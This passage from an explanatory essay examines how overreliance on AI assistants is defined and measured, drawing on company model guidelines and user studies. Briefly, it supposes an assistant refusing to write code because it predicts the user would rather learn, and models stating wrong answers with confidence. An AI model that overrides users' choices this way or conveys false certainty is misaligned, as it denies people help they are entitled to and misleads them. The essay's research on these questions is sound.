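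The definition seems less reasonable when a patient with a cold takes antibiotics because an assistant wrongly recommends them. The patient wants to recover and does, because colds usually clear up without treatment. The definition therefore counts this as appropriate reliance, even though the antibiotics did nothing for the cold and might have had side effects. Repairing the definition of overreliance does not help, since it still covers only people who failed to reach their goals. To classify this case as overreliance, one would also have to consider whether the assistant contributed to the recovery, or count avoiding unnecessary medicine among the patient's goals.

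### What people would endorse on reflection

The AI company Anthropic uses a different standard in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document that describes how the company wants its assistant, Claude, to behave and that it uses in training. Under this standard, acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if they have said that they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is not in their interest.

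By this standard, whether copying the assistant's answers counts as overreliance depends on why the user is answering the hundred questions. If the user only wants a high score, they would probably endorse copying everything, which raises their score from 60 to 90. If they are practicing for an exam they must sit alone, they would probably not endorse copying any answers, even the 90 correct ones. There are then 0 unacceptable cases in the first situation and 100 in the second, whereas a researcher who measured only the score would count the 10 wrong answers in both.

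This assumes that the user reflects on the policy without knowing which answers were wrong, since a user who knew would regret copying those 10. Askell and colleagues do not specify how much the reflecting person knows. If that person had full hindsight, the standard would become another way of judging reliance by its result.

Without hindsight, it classifies the lawyers more sensibly. The careful lawyer would probably endorse having relied on the assistant and a database search, whatever happened to the motion. After thinking about what a lawyer certifies to the court, the careless lawyer would probably not endorse having filed unread citations. But a reckless lawyer might think it over and decide that the time saved was worth the risk. The client and the court would also bear that risk, and the lawyer's endorsement does not show that they would accept it.

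Another passage in the constitution sets a stricter test for information and advice. Askell and colleagues accept that people can healthily depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia even when they can't verify the information, but only if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This resembles the causal test for warranted trust. The reckless lawyer would fail the constitution's test if he or she kept pasting in citations from an assistant known to invent them, even if the lawyer endorsed doing so.

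OpenAI also discusses users' considered wishes in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Writing code for someone, which lets them do more, could fit that definition, and so could teaching them to write it.

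*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

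The passage is about interpreting what users want rather than about reliance, but it shows a difficulty with Anthropic's standard, which is that someone has to predict what a person would endorse, and the prediction may be wrong. An assistant that refused to write code because it predicted that the user would rather learn could be overriding a considered choice. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid paternalism and to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Researchers can avoid guessing more simply, by explaining the likely consequences of different kinds of reliance and then asking people which kinds they endorse.

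### A single mistake and a lasting dependence

The exam example shows that people may object to reliance because of what it does to them over time, even when each answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues call this lasting pattern of reliance overdependence. A tourist who asks an assistant for a train time once and misses the train because the answer was wrong has overrelied without being dependent. An immigrant who has an assistant translate every letter for ten years may never learn the language, even if every translation is good.

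Under the goal-based definition, the immigrant relied appropriately each time, because the goal was to understand the letter. Whether they would endorse this habit on reflection depends on whether they wanted to learn the language. The endorsement criterion can therefore apply to habits as well as single acts, but the goal-based definition can count dependence as a failure only if the goal includes keeping or gaining a skill.

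Ibrahim and colleagues fear that language models could weaken broad abilities such as writing and critical reasoning, in which the models are not yet reliably correct. They are less worried that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. More accurate language models would weaken the point about reliability, but people would still need critical reasoning to evaluate information from other sources. They also need it to recognise the assistant's mistakes, so losing it through dependence on the assistant can lead to more overreliance.

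Counts of overreliance can hide this loss of skill. Suppose an assistant fails to fix 10 of every 100 bugs a programmer gives it, and the programmer could have fixed 4 of those 10 alone. After several years of handing over every bug, the programmer could fix only 1 of 10 such bugs. The original goal-based definition gives 10 cases of overreliance in both periods, while the repaired definition gives 4 at first and 1 later. Under the repaired definition, the programmer's reliance appears to have improved, even though the same number of bugs remain unfixed. A researcher would have to test the programmer without the assistant to detect the loss.

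Emotional dependence may not involve a task at all. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people who use a model for comfort or companionship and form inappropriate attachments to it, which may displace their relationships with other people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

OpenAI tests for this problem separately, under the name "Emotional Reliance". Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests as checking whether a model's replies break the company's rules about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Another language model grades the replies. The tests can show whether ChatGPT says things that the company thinks encourage dependence, but finding out whether people have become dependent would require following the users.

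## Answers whose correctness is uncertain, partial or disputed

Many factual and technical answers, like career and relationship advice, are hard to mark as right or wrong. The user may be unable to tell whether an answer is right, the answer may mix true and false sentences, or experts may disagree about it. Each of these difficulties can change how many cases of overreliance a researcher counts, even if users behave the same way.

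### Confident answers that are wrong

When people cannot judge an answer themselves, they may go by how confident it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measure the danger of this with a figure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = P(answer is wrong | confident wording) × P(user relies on it | confident wording)

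To estimate the first factor, they gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. They prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in each answer, and classified the phrases as weak, moderate or strong. The second factor came from a separate experiment with speakers of English and one other language. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

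| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when confident | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk for GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong when confident | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% |
| Overreliance risk for Llama 3.1 8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

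Newer models are much more accurate than these, but their wording is not necessarily a better guide to whether an answer is correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 more recent models and found that accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) can diverge substantially across model families.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether those answers are right or wrong. Participants in this experiment could not do otherwise because they never saw the answers. When people read whole answers, the product is too high if they notice mistakes, as they might, and too low if wrong answers tend to sound more plausible than right ones.

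The figure also leaves out every answer that is not worded confidently. Suppose the assistant words 80 of the hundred answers confidently and hedges the other 20, and that 4 of the confident answers and 6 of the hedged ones are wrong. If the user copies all 100, the overreliance risk is 5%, half what it would be if the assistant had worded everything confidently, but the user accepts 10 wrong answers either way. The figure also excludes plain statements such as "The answer is...", although Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express their confidence unless prompted and that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident ones.

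Rathi and colleagues conclude that people overrely on confident wording, since they follow it often enough to run a high risk of accepting errors. But participants saw only the opening words of each answer, so they could not tell which answers were wrong, even though the model's errors may have been systematic. GPT-4o's confident English answers were right about 89% of the time. If the alternative is guessing, a person who does not know the capital of Kiribati would do better to accept such an answer, and by Fok and Weld's standard this is not overreliance.

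People in the experiment could instead look up the answer, which would presumably have been more accurate but slower. If looking it up always gave the right answer, it would be worth doing whenever a mistake would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay. The 7.47% therefore cannot show whether people relied too much on GPT-4o without some estimate of how bad a mistake and the delay would be.

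The case against relying on the smaller Llama model is stronger. Its confident German answers were wrong 77% of the time, so under IBM's "likely incorrect" wording, every one that a person followed would count as overreliance, even those that were right. This raises the count from about 48 to 62 per hundred confident answers. However, participants knew only that they were dealing with an AI agent, not which model had produced the wording. The difference between the two models' scores reflects how often each model was wrong, and is not evidence that people used one more carelessly than the other. Overreliance risk is best understood as a measure of the danger a model's wording poses to readers. A developer could lower it by making the model hedge when it is likely to be wrong, even if users behaved as before.

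### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Longer answers give readers more to judge by. Kim and colleagues tested how 308 participants used this extra material. Each participant answered eight difficult yes/no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose replies the experimenters had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants did not know this. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

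The first two columns below show how often participants agreed with Theta. The third gives their overall score, and the last applies the same rates of agreement to an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Score | Score if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
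| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. If overreliance means accepting incorrect output, explanations increased it and sources reduced it. But with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people who saw only explanations would score about 3 points higher than people who saw only sources, despite accepting more of its errors. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way.

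Much of the agreement with wrong answers may not have been reliance. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so more than half of the participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without seeing Theta's. When participants saw only a wrong answer, 78.2% agreed with it, and Theta may have raised that figure by no more than about 28 percentage points. Participants did not record a first answer, so nobody can work out how many gave up a right one.

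Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the three contradicted answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions had arisen by chance in the prepared replies, so something else about those three questions may also have made the errors easier to spot.

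A participant who noticed the contradiction and answered "no" counts as having rejected Theta's output. Yet unless they already knew the populations, they relied on Theta's figures to reject its conclusion. Scoring the reply claim by claim would record that they accepted two correct figures and rejected a false conclusion.

Sources help only if they are good and people read them. The experiment's sources were all real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When participants opened a source for a wrong answer, they still agreed with the answer 63% of the time.

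A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin conditions, first on their own and then after seeing a language model's answer and the passages it cited. The doctors also judged whether each passage supported the model's answer. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they found some. The numbers are small, and the doctors who found support may have been less sure of their answers to begin with.

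Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, all 15 doctors' decisions to abandon a right answer for one that seemed well supported were overreliance. If overreliance means accepting an answer without justification, perhaps none were. The doctors had looked at the evidence and judged that it supported the answer, which is what advocates of checking ask people to do. Whether they had enough justification depends on how carefully they read the passages.

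### One faulty paragraph in three

Researchers must also decide how much text to treat as a single output. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three-paragraph recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each person saw three recommendations, and in two of them one paragraph broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one. Participants could accept the whole recommendation or select paragraphs they wanted changed. The assistant had first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences.

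| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole faulty recommendation | 39% | 52% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% |

Without the questions, 57% left the faulty paragraph unchanged. This included 39% who accepted the whole recommendation and 18% who asked for changes elsewhere but missed the error. A count of whole recommendations would record that 18% as having rejected a faulty output.

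The choice of unit also affects whether the assistant's questions appear to have made people accept more errors. The increase was statistically significant when each recommendation was treated as one output (39% to 52%), but not when the faulty paragraphs were examined (57% to 66%). Zheng and colleagues do not call either measure overreliance, because participants might request a change simply to suit their own taste.

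Dividing an answer into smaller units does not necessarily settle how many errors a user has accepted. Suppose an assistant gives an engineer the wrong weight limit for a bridge and bases five further calculations on it. If the engineer accepts the whole answer, a researcher could count one error or six, depending on whether conclusions that follow correctly from a false premise count as errors.

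### Measuring how much text people keep

Some researchers measure how much of the assistant's text ends up in the user's, which avoids dividing answers into right and wrong parts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording which components of an answer a user accepts, and calculating the edit distance between drafts and final texts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a number from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones.

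Several studies from 2026 use related measures:

- *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) calculates the share of an essay's characters that came from AI suggestions, as well as how many suggestions the writer accepted and how many of those they modified.
- *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) looks for sequences of words that match the AI's text. It also looks for paraphrases by comparing the meanings of passages, and leaves out any that were already in the user's own prompt.
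- *Offloading Score* (2026) distinguishes reusing content almost unchanged, such as by pasting in a command, from adapting an idea or method to one's own work.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested how closely people's writing would resemble an AI suggestion they had not seen. They asked 47 people to do two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without, and compared every text with the suggestion for that task. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, texts averaged 0.676 when the writer had seen the suggestion and 0.642 when the writer had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the similarity therefore arose without the AI. With the suggestion, the share of distinct words in common rose from 9.3% to 10.8%, and agreement in sentiment rose from 0.040 to 0.092.

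Seeing the suggestion evidently influenced people's writing a little, but none of these numbers is evidence that they relied on it too much. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions and removed any misleading or incorrect content, so nobody could overrely by accepting an error. Despite the paper's title, they call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for adoption that proves harmful. They suggest adoption becomes a concern if, for example, writers do not realise how much the AI has shaped their text, or if a teacher set the task to find out what students think.

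A smaller follow-up shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of measure. Welzel and Vincent built an editor with a panel of bars showing how closely a draft resembles AI text, and watched four students use it. One tried to lower the bars, while another looked at the panel and said, "I could rely more on it".

Similarity is an especially poor guide to overreliance on technical text, where a small change can matter a great deal. Suppose an assistant writes "The notice period is 30 days." and the contract says 90. A user who checks the contract and corrects the mistake changes one character out of 29, so the edit distance is only 0.03. By this measure, that user relied on the assistant almost as much as one who pasted the sentence without reading it.

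The share of a long text that a user keeps does not show whether the user relied on it too much. If 90 of a report's 100 sentences are true, a user who deletes the 10 false ones keeps 90% of the text, and so does a user who deletes 10 true ones. Calling the second user overreliant requires another standard, such as whether each sentence was correct or whether the user had grounds to believe it. A rule against keeping more than half of the assistant's text would classify even the user who removed every error as overreliant.

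### Borderline X-rays

Scoring each sentence would work if everyone agreed on which sentences were correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show what can happen when experts disagree. They studied an image classifier, not a language model. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with the classifier's help and once without. Baltay and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a student's final decision matched a wrong verdict from the classifier.

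The images came from a public collection that labelled half of them healthy and half diseased. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees regraded them and placed 23 of the 50 in a borderline category. Baltay and colleagues needed a rule for handling these borderline images to decide when the classifier was wrong, and they tried three on the same decisions.

| How the images were scored | Decisions scored | Cases of over-reliance | What students wrongly accepted |
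|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2,550 | About 398 (15.6%) | Missed disease and false alarms |
| Panel's grades, borderline images left out | 1,377 | 107 (7.8%) | Missed disease only |
| Panel's grades, borderline images counted as healthy | 2,550 | 354 (13.9%) | 247 false alarms and 107 cases of missed disease |
| Panel's grades, borderline images counted as diseased | 2,550 | 533 (20.9%) | Missed disease only |

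The classifier had labelled 9 of the 23 borderline images diseased and 14 healthy. How these images are counted changes the amount of over-reliance, even though the students' answers stay the same. Counting all 23 as healthy makes the 9 diseased labels wrong, so the 247 times students agreed with them become over-reliance. Counting all 23 as diseased makes the 14 healthy labels wrong instead, which adds 426 cases of over-reliance to the original 107.

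The choice of rule could also change what a hospital does about the problem. It might train people to look again at images the classifier labels "healthy" if all the errors are missed disease, or to question the label "diseased" if most are false alarms. Baltay and colleagues warn against treating either pattern as a fact about the students. Even the result with borderline images left out depended on which images remained. The classifier had correctly labelled all 6 clearly healthy images, so there were no false alarms for the students to accept.

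The panel's grades can't simply replace the original labels as the truth either, because the three members' agreement on the full grading scale was only slightly better than chance before they discussed the images. Baltay and colleagues therefore present the grades as a competing standard and recommend that researchers report how they handled ambiguous cases.

The same difficulty can arise with language models because it comes from defining overreliance by whether an output was wrong, whatever the type of AI. Experts can also disagree about an interpretation of a statute or a proposed software fix. Suppose experts dispute 10 of the assistant's answers to the hundred questions, of which the answer key marks 4 wrong and 6 right. The user who copied every answer overrelied 6 times if all 10 disputed answers are right, and 16 times if all 10 are wrong. Long answers can widen this range because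 each may contain several disputed claims.

The assistant's accuracy could be anywhere from 84% to 94%, depending on how the same 10 disputes are resolved. This range matters for definitions based on expected performance or a rational user.

More expert opinions would not necessarily resolve the borderline X-rays. The panel used "borderline" for images that did not clearly fit "healthy" or "diseased", so forcing them into either category loses information. The classifier had to choose one of those two, although it also displayed its certainty. A language model can label an image borderline instead. If it does, and a user records the knee as healthy, the user has not accepted a wrong answer from the model, whichever rule the researcher applies.
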